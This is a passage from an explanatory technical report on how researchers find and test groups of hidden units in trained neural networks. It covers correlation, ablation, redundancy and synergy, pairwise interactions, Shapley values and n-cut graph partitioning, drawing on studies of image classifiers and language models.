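# Measuring modularity and functional grouping of hidden units in trained neural networks

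## What a group of hidden units is and how one is found

An artificial neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a guess at what the image shows. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network, sometimes billions of them, until the outputs are right on a large set of examples. The trained network often works very well, but its design doesn't show which elements work together, or whether it has distinct parts at all. Researchers who study modularity try to find out whether a trained network divides into parts that each do a separate job, and how to tell if it does.

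### One small network

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, worked with a small classifier that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Its input is the 784 pixel values of a 28 by 28 image, and its output is ten scores, one per digit. The network has two hidden layers of 64 units each.

A hidden unit, also called a neuron, multiplies each number in the layer before it by a weight and adds up the results together with a constant called the bias. If the sum is negative, the unit outputs zero; otherwise it outputs the sum. This gives hⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ + bⱼ), where xᵢ are the incoming numbers, wᵢⱼ are the weights and bⱼ is the bias. The value hⱼ is the unit's activation, which changes with every image, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. There are 784 × 64 = 50,176 weights leading into the first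 hidden layer, 4,096 between the two hidden layers and 640 leading to the output. No weight joins two units in the same layer, which Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino had to work around to group such units in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (2017).

Correlation measures how closely two units' activations move together. For the classifier, we can calculate it from both units' activations on a thousand images. The correlation is near 1 if the activations rise and fall together, near −1 if one rises as the other falls, and near 0 if they have no linear relationship.

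Ablation means switching units off, usually by setting their activations to zero, and measuring what changes. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of digits the network still gets right. KL divergence is a finer measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. If p is the set of ten probabilities computed from the classifier's scores with every unit working, and q is the set after the ablation, the KL divergence is Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). Suppose the intact network gives an image a 90% chance of being a 7 and a 10% chance of being a 1, and the ablation shifts these to 60% and 40%. The top answer is still 7, so accuracy does not change, but the KL divergence is about 0.23 (with natural logarithms).

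Researchers often compare networks that differ only in how they trained them, and four devices come up constantly:

- Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training.
- An L1 penalty adds the absolute sizes of the weights to the loss, the error score that training pushes down, and so drives many weights close to zero.
- An L2 penalty, also known as weight decay, adds the squares of the weights instead, which bears hardest on the large ones.
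- Pruning deletes weights outright, usually the smallest.

### Connections and jobs

"Modular" can describe a network's structure or its function. A network is structurally modular if its connection weights are strong within groups of units and weak between them. It is functionally modular if separate groups of units do separate jobs, whatever the weights are. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor to describe functional modularity. Each module should handle only part of a larger task, respond only to certain kinds of input, and have limited access to information outside itself. Damage to one module should leave the others working.

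A network's weights can be inspected without running it on any data, but connection strengths alone don't show what the units compute. Two halves with few connections between them may not do different things, because if both see the whole input, each could do the entire job. Even a few connections can also carry a lot of information. Béna and Goodman built a network from two halves that each see their own handwritten digit. For their task, each half needs to learn only whether the two digits match in parity (odd or even). If the connections between the halves can carry much more than this one yes-or-no fact, each half may pick up the other's digit as well.

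Different jobs also don't imply separate wiring. Lange and colleagues point out that knowing what an object is helps in working out where it is, so a group of units that identifies objects and a group that locates them could benefit from exchanging a lot of information. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) compare units to wires and point out that two jobs can pass through the same units but use different weights.

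Jobs can be separate even when no unit serves only one of them. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) considers this possibility. Suppose job A depends only on the sum of two units' activations, h₁ + h₂, and job B only on their difference, h₁ − h₂. Switching off either unit damages both jobs, but setting the sum to zero while leaving the difference unchanged damages only A. The two jobs occupy different subspaces, which are sets of directions in a layer's activity, and each direction may mix many units. A search for groups of units would miss this separation.

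### Groups and modules

A clustering algorithm set to find twelve groups will return twelve, even from random numbers. In this report, a group is therefore any set of units that a clustering method returns, whether or not it has a function. A module is a group that a test has shown to have a function of its own.

Papers define and name these groups in different ways. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) uses "module" for any set of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest of the network, while other papers write "cluster" or "community". Lange and colleagues, who use "module" for a cluster of similar units, warn that the graph-theory sense of the word differs from the engineering one. Csordás and colleagues object that groups defined by connections or activity statistics may not match any function. They instead specify a function first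 and then find the weights it needs.

A compromise is to keep the clustering and then test the groups. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested for two properties. A group is important if removing it hurts the network's performance, and coherent if its neurons respond to the same features of the input. They treated both as proxies because neither shows what the group does.

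### Why people look for modules

Modularity is attractive mainly because a network too large to understand as a whole might be understandable in parts. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) describe this benefit as transparency, since an analyst could inspect each module and then combine the findings into an account of the entire system. Modules could also make repair easier. If a fault sits in one module, an engineer can retrain or replace that module without disturbing the others, and Csordás and colleagues note that disjoint modules would keep new training from overwriting old skills. Modules could similarly help someone remove one ability from a network and keep the rest.

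Watanabe and colleagues also wanted to split a trained network into smaller independent networks that run faster, and to use its modularity as a sign of how well training had gone.

This depends on the parts being modules in the strict sense. If they are only groups, deleting one may remove pieces of several abilities at once.

### The procedure, step by step

Finding groups of hidden units takes six steps, though not every study uses all of them. The choice made at each step can change which groups are found in the same network.

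1. Choose the units. The decision is what counts as a unit and how much of the network to include. Lange and colleagues took one hidden layer at a time. Filan and colleagues took the whole classifier, input pixels and outputs included, and in convolutional networks (image networks that slide small filters across the picture) they counted each filter's output, or channel, as one unit. A language model has far too many neurons for a full comparison of every pair, so some selection has to come first. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, keep the five neurons in each layer that most influence the model's prediction on a given text.

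2. Score how each pair of units is related. The decision is what "related" means. The score can come from the weights, for example the absolute size of the connection between two units in neighbouring layers. It can be an upstream measure, based on how inputs drive the two units, such as the correlation of their activations. Or it can be a downstream measure, based on how the two affect the output or the loss. For a layer of 64 units the scores fill a 64 by 64 table, the similarity matrix, with 2,016 distinct pairs. Most methods also discard the sign, so a pair that always moves in opposite directions counts as closely related.

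3. Cluster the units. The decision is how many groups to allow. Some algorithms need the number in advance: *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* used 4, Filan and colleagues 12, Hod and colleagues 16 or 32 depending on the size of the network. The algorithm that Lange and colleagues used settles the number itself, and Shilov and colleagues run theirs at six levels of fineness and pool the results. There may be no single right answer. *Identification of Natural Modularity*, a forum post from a 2022 research programme, gives the example of a deck of cards, which divides as naturally into four suits as into thirteen face values. The post also notes that n-cut, a common score for how much connection weight leaves the groups, cannot fairly compare splits into different numbers of groups.

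4. Compare the result with chance. Here the decision is which null model to use, that is, what kind of randomised network stands for "no structure". Filan and colleagues shuffle the weights within each layer and cluster the shuffled copy, 50 times over. Every copy has the same weights as the original in different places, so a difference in score must come from their arrangement. Lange and colleagues use the modularity score Q, which has a correction for chance built into its formula, and they also ran the analysis on 500 untrained networks. Shuffled and untrained networks are different baselines, and a trained network may stand out from one and not the other.

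5. Ablate the groups. Several decisions come together at this point: what to put in place of the missing activations, what to measure, and what to compare the damage with. Removing any large set of neurons is likely to do some harm, so Hod and colleagues set each group against 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer. Shilov and colleagues replace activations with zero and measure KL divergence. They run the test both ways, removing the group and then keeping it while removing almost all the other neurons in the same layers. The strictest standard is double dissociation, in which removing one group harms only one task and removing another group harms only the other.

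6. Compare networks. A researcher who wants to know whether, say, dropout makes networks more modular has to decide what to hold equal: architecture, data, accuracy, the number of groups. Training starts from random weights, so one network per condition is too few. Lange and colleagues trained nine networks at each of 30 settings, 270 in all, and threw out those with an accuracy below 80%.

### A short history

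Watanabe and colleagues, at the Japanese company NTT, posted their first paper in March 2017, though later authors usually date the series from 2018. They borrowed community detection from network science, where the usual methods look for groups whose members connect to one another. Units in the same layer never connect to one another, so they instead grouped units that have similar connections to the layers on either side. In a follow-up, *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018), they tried to explain each group's role by relating it to particular inputs and outputs.

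In 2020, Filan and colleagues grouped neurons by their weights alone in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*. They replaced that paper in 2021 with two others, *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, which also used weights, and a paper with Hod on whether the groups serve any function. The same year, Béna and Goodman first tested the gap between structure and function experimentally, in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*. In 2022, Lange and colleagues grouped units by activity and effect instead of weights, and introduced the distinction between upstream and downstream measures.

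Nearly all of these studies used image networks, many of them tiny. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) was an early attempt on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and more followed in 2025. *NEAT* (2025) clustered the neurons of language models by their link to a concept and switched off whole clusters at once. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped features instead of neurons. Their features came from a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a long list of rarely active components. Such features had become a more common unit of study than neurons.

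In 2026 several teams returned to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argued for this approach in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) identified, in six language models, the neurons that most support each of a set of tasks, and compared how much these groups of neurons overlap. Shilov and colleagues ran ten million passages of text through Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and looked for neurons that repeatedly appeared together, without starting from a list of tasks. Saha and colleagues searched for subspaces, dropping the requirement that a module consist of whole units.

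## Why hidden units cannot be understood one at a time

In a feedforward network, where numbers flow only from input to output, units in the same layer don't affect each other's activations. A unit's activation would stay the same if someone deleted every other unit in its layer. But the next layer combines the activations, and one unit's effect on the output usually depends on the other units' activations at the time. Researchers therefore can't study the units separately and add up what they find.

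### Independence given the input

Write x for everything the layer receives and h₁, …, hₙ for the activations of its units. Conditional independence means that

p(h₁, …, hₙ | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂ | x) × … × p(hₙ | x).

The probability of a whole pattern of activations, given the input, is the product of the probabilities of the separate units. Someone who knows the input learns nothing more about one unit from the value of another.

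The product formula is trivially true for the digit classifier, because each unit has exactly one value per image, and anyone who knows the image and the weights can calculate every activation. The formula is informative only when the units behave randomly, as they do in a restricted Boltzmann machine, an older design in which each hidden unit switches on with a probability that depends on the input units. "Restricted" means that units within a layer are not connected to each other, which is why the product formula holds. In an unrestricted Boltzmann machine, the hidden units are connected, so knowing that one is on changes the odds for its neighbours even when the input stays the same.

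Dropout, the more familiar case, randomly silences each unit independently of the others, so the units are independent for a fixed x. The formula would not hold if dropout silenced units in pairs.

Whether two units are independent also depends on which input we fix. Suppose dropout acts on the first hidden layer and we hold only the image constant. The second layer then receives slightly different activations on every pass. If two second-layer units rely on the same first-layer unit, their activations will fall together whenever dropout removes it. The two units are therefore dependent given the image alone, even though they are independent given the first layer's activations.

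Because units within a layer are not connected to each other, we can swap two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, and the network still computes exactly the same function. The next layer just adds up the same numbers in a different order. A layer of 64 units has 64!, or about 10⁸⁹, such orderings. The numbering of units is therefore arbitrary, and unit 12 has no more to do with unit 13 than with unit 50. Some designs do mark out groups, such as the attention heads of a transformer, but any grouping of ordinary hidden units has to come from the trained weights or the network's behaviour.

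### Where correlation comes from

Units that compute independently can still rise and fall together. The law of total covariance splits the covariance of two units (their correlation before rescaling) into two parts:

Cov(h₁, h₂) = E[Cov(h₁, h₂ | x)] + Cov(E[h₁ | x], E[h₂ | x]).

Here E means an average. The first term is the covariance that remains when the input is fixed, averaged over inputs, and it is zero because the units are conditionally independent given the input. The second term measures how the units' average responses vary together as the input changes. All the correlation between units in one layer therefore comes from their shared input.

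Suppose the input is a signal that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Two units each copy it, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. Each unit averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 when the signal is +1 and −0.8 when it is −1. At a fixed signal, the covariance between the units is 0 because their errors are independent. Across signals, the covariance is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the correlation is also 0.64 because each unit has a variance of 1. If the signal is unknown, seeing the first unit at +1 raises the probability that the second is at +1 from 50% to 82%. Once the signal is known to be +1, that probability is 90% regardless of the first unit's value.

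The correlation between two hidden units depends on both the network and the dataset. Suppose one unit responds to the brightness of the left half of a picture and another to the brightness of the right half. In ordinary photographs, the brightness of the two halves varies together, so the units correlate strongly even though they read different pixels. In pictures where the brightness of each half varies independently, the correlation disappears, although the network's weights are the same. Lange and colleagues therefore count covariance as an upstream measure. Correlation is neither necessary nor sufficient for two units to share a function.

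### Redundancy and synergy

Suppose a network's output is y = min(1, h₁ + h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are hidden units. The network can compute this with one later ReLU unit, since min(1, s) = 1 − max(0, 1 − s). When both hidden units are at 1, setting either one to 0 leaves y at 1, but setting both to 0 takes y to 0. A researcher who removed each unit in turn, restoring it before removing the next, would report that neither matters, although together they produce the entire output.

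The two units are redundant, so removing either one alone leaves y unchanged. Calculating slopes instead of removing units also wrongly suggests that neither unit matters, because at a sum of 2 a slight change to either one does not change y. If three units each suffice, removing any two still does nothing. In general, a test must remove all k copies together to detect their effect.

The opposite case is synergy. Let h₁ and h₂ be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let y = h₁ XOR h₂, which is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. Knowing only h₁ leaves y equally likely to be 0 or 1, because h₂ is as likely to match h₁ as to differ from it. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, so each unit alone carries 0 bits about y and the pair carries 1. A researcher who compared only h₁ with the output would therefore find no relationship, even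 with a million inputs.

Removing a unit and observing its activity each detect only one of the two examples. Removal detects the XOR units, because with h₁ fixed at zero the output equals h₂ and is wrong half the time. Observation detects the redundant units if both follow the same signal, because each then predicts the output perfectly. Using both methods would catch these pure examples, but it would not show that the two units in each pair belong together. The XOR units have a correlation of 0, so a method that groups units by correlation would put them in different groups.

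If we add a third unit equal to h₁ XOR h₂ to the layer, every pair among the three units is independent, but any two together determine the third. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that scoring units in pairs can't detect this kind of dependence. They regard such cases as pathological and leave a measure for whole groups to future work, partly because its values would depend on group size.

### Six neurons after "an"

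Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that favour words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". These neurons show redundancy, and the group was small enough for the researchers to test all 64 subsets, using 100 texts. For each subset, they kept its neurons working, switched off the rest of the six, and measured the mean KL divergence from the unaltered model's next-word prediction.

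| Neurons removed | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None of the six | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Removing the six neurons one at a time would suggest that all of them are dispensable, even though the neuron in layer 14 can produce most of the group's effect alone. It holds the divergence to 0.68 when the other five are off. Removing it while the others are active makes almost no difference, and just two of them, the neurons in layers 5 and 12, are enough to keep the divergence at about 0.2. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which neurons make unequal contributions that can partly substitute for one another.

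The test conditions limit what we can conclude from these numbers. Before removing any of the six neurons, the researchers had switched off nearly every other neuron in the six layers involved, leaving on only four others, which matter on many texts. In the full model, further neurons might also compensate for a missing one. The researchers also chose only texts on which the divergence was at most 0.2 with all six working and at least 0.7 with none working. The low first row and the high last row therefore follow partly from the choice of texts, but that choice did not require single removals to be harmless.

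These six neurons are in six different layers, so they aren't conditionally independent in the way that units of one layer are. The input to the neuron in layer 14 depends partly on the neuron in layer 5. Removing an early neuron changes the input to the later ones, and each of the 64 measurements includes these indirect effects.

Other groups in the same model behave differently. Seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 help the model repeat a name from earlier in a text, such as the name of a file. Removing one of them, in layer 23, raises the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37 and does more damage than removing all six "an" neurons. Removing neurons one at a time would therefore reveal this one, but a researcher cannot know before the experiment which kind of group they are studying.

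### Selective units and decodable information

Much early work on single neurons looked for selective ones, such as a unit that responds to pictures of cats and little else. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether selective units matter more to a network than other units. They scored each unit by (a − b)/(a + b), where a is its mean activation on the class that activates it most and b is its mean activation on all other classes. The score runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to all classes, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one. They then removed units one at a time and recorded how much the network's error rose.

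In a network trained on MNIST digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was near zero (0.095), and removing many highly selective units did almost no harm. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, mainly because of the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, selective units were no more important than others either. The results were similar when the researchers replaced selectivity with mutual information, which also captures units that carry a little information about many classes.

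This is good evidence that the picture a unit responds to most strongly is a poor guide to the unit's importance. It is weaker evidence about which units are important, because importance was measured by removing one unit at a time. A selective unit with a backup elsewhere in the layer would count as unimportant, just like either unit in the min(1, h₁ + h₂) example. Morcos and colleagues suspected that such backups exist, and argued that a network can guard against dropout by copying one unit's information to a few others.

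They also removed units cumulatively, in random order, until none were left. Among 200 networks with the same design and training images, the five that did best on new images withstood this better than the five that did worst. This suggests that researchers learn least from removing single units in the networks that work best.

Language researchers had a related difficulty with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property such as tense or gender from a network's activations. A common method ranked neurons by their usefulness to a probe, then judged the ranking by how well the same probe did with only the top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested several rankings and probes on a multilingual version of the language model BERT. BERT represents each word with 768 numbers at every layer, and they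 treated each number as a neuron. In about half of the 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer they tested, one probe did better with neurons in random order, or even in reverse order of importance, than another probe did with the neurons it ranked highest. High accuracy could therefore be due to a good probe as easily as a good choice of neurons.

Their second objection was that a network may contain information it doesn't use. A probe can find gender in a neuron even if no later layer uses that neuron to determine gender. Antverg and Belinkov tested which neurons the model used by changing their values and observing its output. In most cases they could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in the two later layers they tested, without raising the model's error rate. Because zeroing neurons revealed so little, they instead shifted each selected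 neuron towards its average value for the opposite label, for example from masculine to feminine, with the largest shifts for the highest-ranked neurons.

For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons in this way made 49% of the model's predictions wrong, and 37% of all predictions were the right word in the wrong form. Setting 50 top-ranked neurons to zero made only 1% of predictions wrong, and none of those errors were of that kind. Redundancy is a plausible explanation. When 50 neurons are set to zero, the other 718 still carry the correct gender, but they may not outweigh 50 neurons shifted strongly toward the wrong one. However, the shifts were up to eight times the average difference between the genders. The result therefore shows that the model responds to large changes in those neurons, but only suggests that it depends on them in normal use.

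### Removing units together

The obvious remedy is to remove several units at once, but there are usually too many combinations to test. A layer of 64 units allows 64 single removals, 2,016 pairs and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ subsets. The six layers that hold the "an" neurons contain 86,016 neurons of this type, which makes 3.7 billion pairs, and each test means running the model on many texts. Antverg and Belinkov note that finding the best set of a given size is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Shilov and colleagues could test every subset only because they already had a group of six.

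#### Interaction terms

Testing pairs is affordable in small layers. Let v(S) be the network's performance when only the units in the set S are working, and let N be the full set. The interaction between units i and j in the intact network is

I = v(N) − v(N without i) − v(N without j) + v(N without both).

If the two units contribute separately, the performance loss from removing both equals the sum of the losses from removing each, and I is zero. I is negative if each unit can compensate for the other's removal, and positive if each depends on the other. The "an" neurons in layers 5 and 14 are an example of the negative case, with performance measured as negative KL divergence. Removing either neuron alone lowers performance by at most 0.01, but removing both lowers it by 0.59. Almost all of the damage therefore comes from removing them together, and I is about −0.57 or slightly lower.

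Interactions between pairs of units can be used as the entries of a similarity matrix, so they are a natural starting point for grouping units. However, they miss redundancy among three or more units. If three units are copies and any one of them is enough, removing two has no effect, so all three pairs have an interaction of zero in the intact network. Repeating the calculation with different sets of other units switched off detects the copies, but it requires many more tests.

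#### Shapley values

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members, and researchers have since applied it to neurons. Start with every unit off, switch them on one at a time in random order, and note how much performance rises when unit i joins. The Shapley value φᵢ is the average of that rise over all possible orders. Written as a sum over sets, with n units in total and C(n − 1, |S|) for the number of sets of size |S| that leave out unit i, it is

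φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|), summed over all sets S that leave out i.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) lists the properties that uniquely determine this formula. A unit that never changes performance gets a value of zero. Two units that are interchangeable in every setting get equal values. If performance is the sum of two measures, a unit's value is the sum of its values on each. The values of all the units add up to the whole network's gain in performance over a network with every unit off.

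For the redundant pair, v is 0 with both units off and 1 otherwise. If h₁ is turned on first, it raises performance from 0 to 1, so its contribution is 1. If it is turned on second, performance is already 1, so its contribution is 0. The Shapley value of h₁ is the average of the two, 0.5, and h₂ has the same value. The Shapley values therefore split the full output evenly between two units that both scored zero under single removal.

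A Shapley value is still a score for one unit, though, and it doesn't reveal which units work together. Three different rules for combining two units, both at 1, give the same values:

| Output | One unit on | Loss from removing one | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, h₁ + h₂) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| (h₁ + h₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| h₁ × h₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |

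In the first row either unit alone is enough, in the second each unit contributes half the performance, and in the third the output needs both units. The Shapley values are identical in all three rows, and only the interaction differs. The XOR pair is like the third row. If performance is the share of correct outputs, it is 50% with either or both units off and 100% with both on. Each unit therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.25, and the interaction is +0.5.

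Biologists needed these methods before AI researchers did, because animals also tolerate the loss of single genes and neurons. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced Shapley values as a way to analyse experiments that damage several parts of a nervous system at once. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) applied the method to the worm *C. elegans* in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*. Earlier experimenters had used a laser to test only 31 of the 256 possible combinations of damage to eight pairs of sensory neurons. The researchers trained a statistical model on those 31 to estimate the rest, and it accounted for 65% to 80% of the variation in held-out results. For three of the four chemicals they studied, two of the neuron pairs each contributed less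 to the worm's movement towards the chemical when the other was intact.

Any combination of units in an artificial network can be tested, given enough time. Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. In each run, they switched filters off one after another in a random order, replacing each filter's output with its average over many images, and credited the filter with the resulting drop in accuracy. Two shortcuts made this practical. They stopped each run once the network had lost so much accuracy that further removals hardly mattered, and they kept testing only those filters whose place in the top 100 was still in doubt. On a smaller network of 2,976 filters, the second shortcut reduced the tests per filter from around 100,000 to fewer than 10,000 for most filters, which is still far more computation than removing each filter once.

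Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. The researchers also used Shapley values to rank filters by their importance to one class of image, such as zebras or carousels. In the four classes they report, removing the top-ranked filters did more damage than removing filters chosen by weight size, response strength or the effect of removing each alone. The researchers removed the filters together in all these tests, so the results show that a small set of filters is critical, but not that each filter in it is.

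Shapley values and single removals can disagree sharply about a neuron's importance. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a human. Silencing neuron 0 barely affected the score, but cutting only its connection to itself did more harm than cutting any other connection, even though silencing the neuron also removes that connection. This is probably because the neuron without its loop still sends signals to the rest of the network, and those signals disrupt play. When the researchers calculated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, neuron 0 ranked first. They also found a few pairs of elements in which damaging one disrupted play and then damaging the other restored it, an effect that neuroscientists know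 from animal brains.

Even testing every part of a system individually may not show what each part does. Fakhar and Hilgetag point to an experiment by Jonas and Kording, who switched off each transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and checked which video games it could still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but each carried out a simple operation that the chip happened to need there, not a function specific to that game.

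### Units that matter alone

Single units are still worth studying. Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity for a class is a poor predictor of its importance, but they say explicitly that this doesn't show that all units are equally important or that importance is unpredictable. They also didn't measure selectivity for features simpler than a whole class, such as a texture or an edge. Despite their criticisms, Antverg and Belinkov defend looking at individual neurons. Changing too many at once caused errors unrelated to the grammatical property they were targeting, so it helped to know which neurons to leave alone.

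Their rankings also showed regularities that chance can't explain. In one layer of the multilingual model, 70 of the 100 neurons that best distinguished singular from plural in Spanish were also among the top 100 for French. Two random selections would share about 13. Some properties involve more neurons than others. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found interjections concentrated in relatively few neurons and verbs spread over many. Its method used a penalty that let either single neurons or groups of them carry a property.

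Shilov and colleagues cite several similar, newer findings. Some neurons recur across separately trained copies of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and others regulate how confident a model's predictions are. In 2026 Tigges and colleagues wrote short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a more recent model, that were good enough to predict when those neurons would be strongly active. These descriptions are useful, but they don't predict what would happen if a neuron were removed. Conversely, a function sometimes depends on a combination of many neurons, none of which has a useful description on its own.

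Single-unit scores also take little enough compute to use as a first filter. The search that found the six "an" neurons began by estimating, for each neuron separately, how strongly a small change in its activation would affect the prediction. A neuron only had to rank among the top five in its layer to stay in the search, and all six did so often enough for the method to connect them. Redundancy could in principle have hidden all six, because a small change to either unit in a fully saturated pair has no effect.

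## Grouping units by their connection weights

There are too many combinations of units to test them all, so a search for groups has to start from something that takes less computation. The connection weights require the least, because the trained network already contains them.

### From a network to a graph

A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges), and each edge can carry a number. Filan and colleagues turn a fully connected network into a graph by making every unit a node and every connection an edge, numbered with the absolute value of its weight. The digit classifier becomes a graph with 922 nodes, including the pixels and the ten output scores, and 54,912 edges. They leave out any unit whose weights have all been pruned.

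Convolutional networks need an extra step, because a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, connects two channels instead of a single weight. Filan and colleagues make each hidden channel a node and use the L1 norm of the grid (the sum of the absolute values) as the edge weight. They leave out the input and the fully connected layers at the end, so a network with three convolutional layers of 64 channels each becomes a graph of 192 nodes. They found essentially the same results with the L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares).

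Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which divides each channel's values by their standard deviation and multiplies them by a learned factor, γ. A channel with large weights may therefore produce no larger outputs than a channel with small ones. To correct for this, the researchers divide the weights by the running standard deviation and multiply them by γ before building the graph.

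The graph omits biases, data and the signs of the weights. Weights of +3 and −3 produce identical edges, so two connections that cancel each other out appear as two strong ones. A unit whose bias is so low that it never switches on keeps all its edges, as does a corner pixel that is black in every image.

The size of a weight can also be arbitrary. If we multiply a hidden ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function, because max(0, 10s) = 10 × max(0, s). But in the graph, the unit's connections to the previous layer are now much stronger relative to its connections to the next layer, so a clustering algorithm could put it in a different group.

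### Scoring a split

The degree of a unit is the sum of the values of its edges. The volume of a group, vol(X), is the sum of its units' degrees, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once at each end, and an edge that leaves the group counts once. The n-cut, short for normalised cut, takes the share of each group's volume that leaves the group and adds up the shares:

n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ),

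where k is the number of groups and W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total value of the edges between group Xᵢ and all other units. Some definitions include a factor of one half, as does the formula that von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, gives, so n-cuts from different papers may differ by a factor of two.

Suppose two units, a and b, feed two others, c and d. The weights are 3 from a to c, 3 from b to d, 1 from a to d and 1 from b to c. Every unit has a degree of 4, so any two units together have a volume of 8.

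| Split | Weight leaving each group | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| {a, c} and {b, d} | 2 | 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5 |
| {a, d} and {b, c} | 6 | 6/8 + 6/8 = 1.5 |
| {a, b} and {c, d} | 8 | 8/8 + 8/8 = 2 |

The best split keeps both strong connections within groups, while the worst divides the units by layer. Units in the same layer have no edges between them, so all the edge weight of a single-layer group connects to units outside it, and the group adds 1 to the n-cut, the most any group can add. Groups with a low n-cut therefore always span at least two layers.

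Minimising only the total weight cut would often separate one weakly connected unit from everything else, as von Luxburg points out. Dividing by volume prevents this, because a lone unit adds 1 to the score however weak its connections are. In the example, splitting off a by itself gives 4/4 + 4/12, or about 1.33.

### Reading the number

Filan and colleagues give a more intuitive interpretation of the n-cut. Each edge has two ends, one at each unit it connects. If we pick one of the k groups uniformly at random, then pick an edge end in that group with probability proportional to the edge's weight, the chance that the edge leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by k. For the best split of the four units, this is 0.5/2, or 25%.

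Their fully connected networks had four hidden layers of 256 units. Before training, dividing these networks into 12 groups gave n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, which means that on average 85% to 87% of a group's connection weight went to other groups. If connections were random and the 12 groups had equal volume, that share would be 11/12, or 92%, and the n-cut would be 11.

Untrained networks score a little better than that, partly because the algorithm searches for the best split of whatever weights it is given. The arrangement in layers also helps. If a network has four layers of equal size and the same weight on every connection, its only structure is its layers. Splitting each layer in half at random gives an n-cut of 1, but separating the first two layers from the last two gives 0.67, because that split cuts only the edges between layers 2 and 3.

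An n-cut is hard to interpret without knowing the network's architecture and the number of groups. With 12 groups, small untrained convolutional networks had values of 10.90 to 10.95, while an untrained version of VGG-16, a much deeper image network, had values of 8.45 to 8.63. An n-cut of 9 would therefore be low for the small networks but high for VGG-16. The n-cut also rises with the number of groups. For pruned digit classifiers, the average was 2.00 with 4 groups, 4.56 with 7 and 7.14 with 10, which puts the chance of leaving a group at 50%, 65% and 71%. For this reason, the researchers also compare each network with shuffled copies of its own weights.

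Even 50% is a large share of connection weight to run between groups. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Very low n-cuts can be misleading too. Some of the networks that Filan and colleagues trained with an L2 penalty had n-cuts near zero, apparently because a few small groups of neurons had almost no connection to the rest. Both the small groups and the large remainder then add almost nothing to the n-cut. The researchers retrained these networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero, because they felt that the low values did not describe most of the network. This was reasonable, but it means their results for the L2 penalty exclude some networks because of their n-cut, the quantity the researchers were measuring.

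### Spectral clustering

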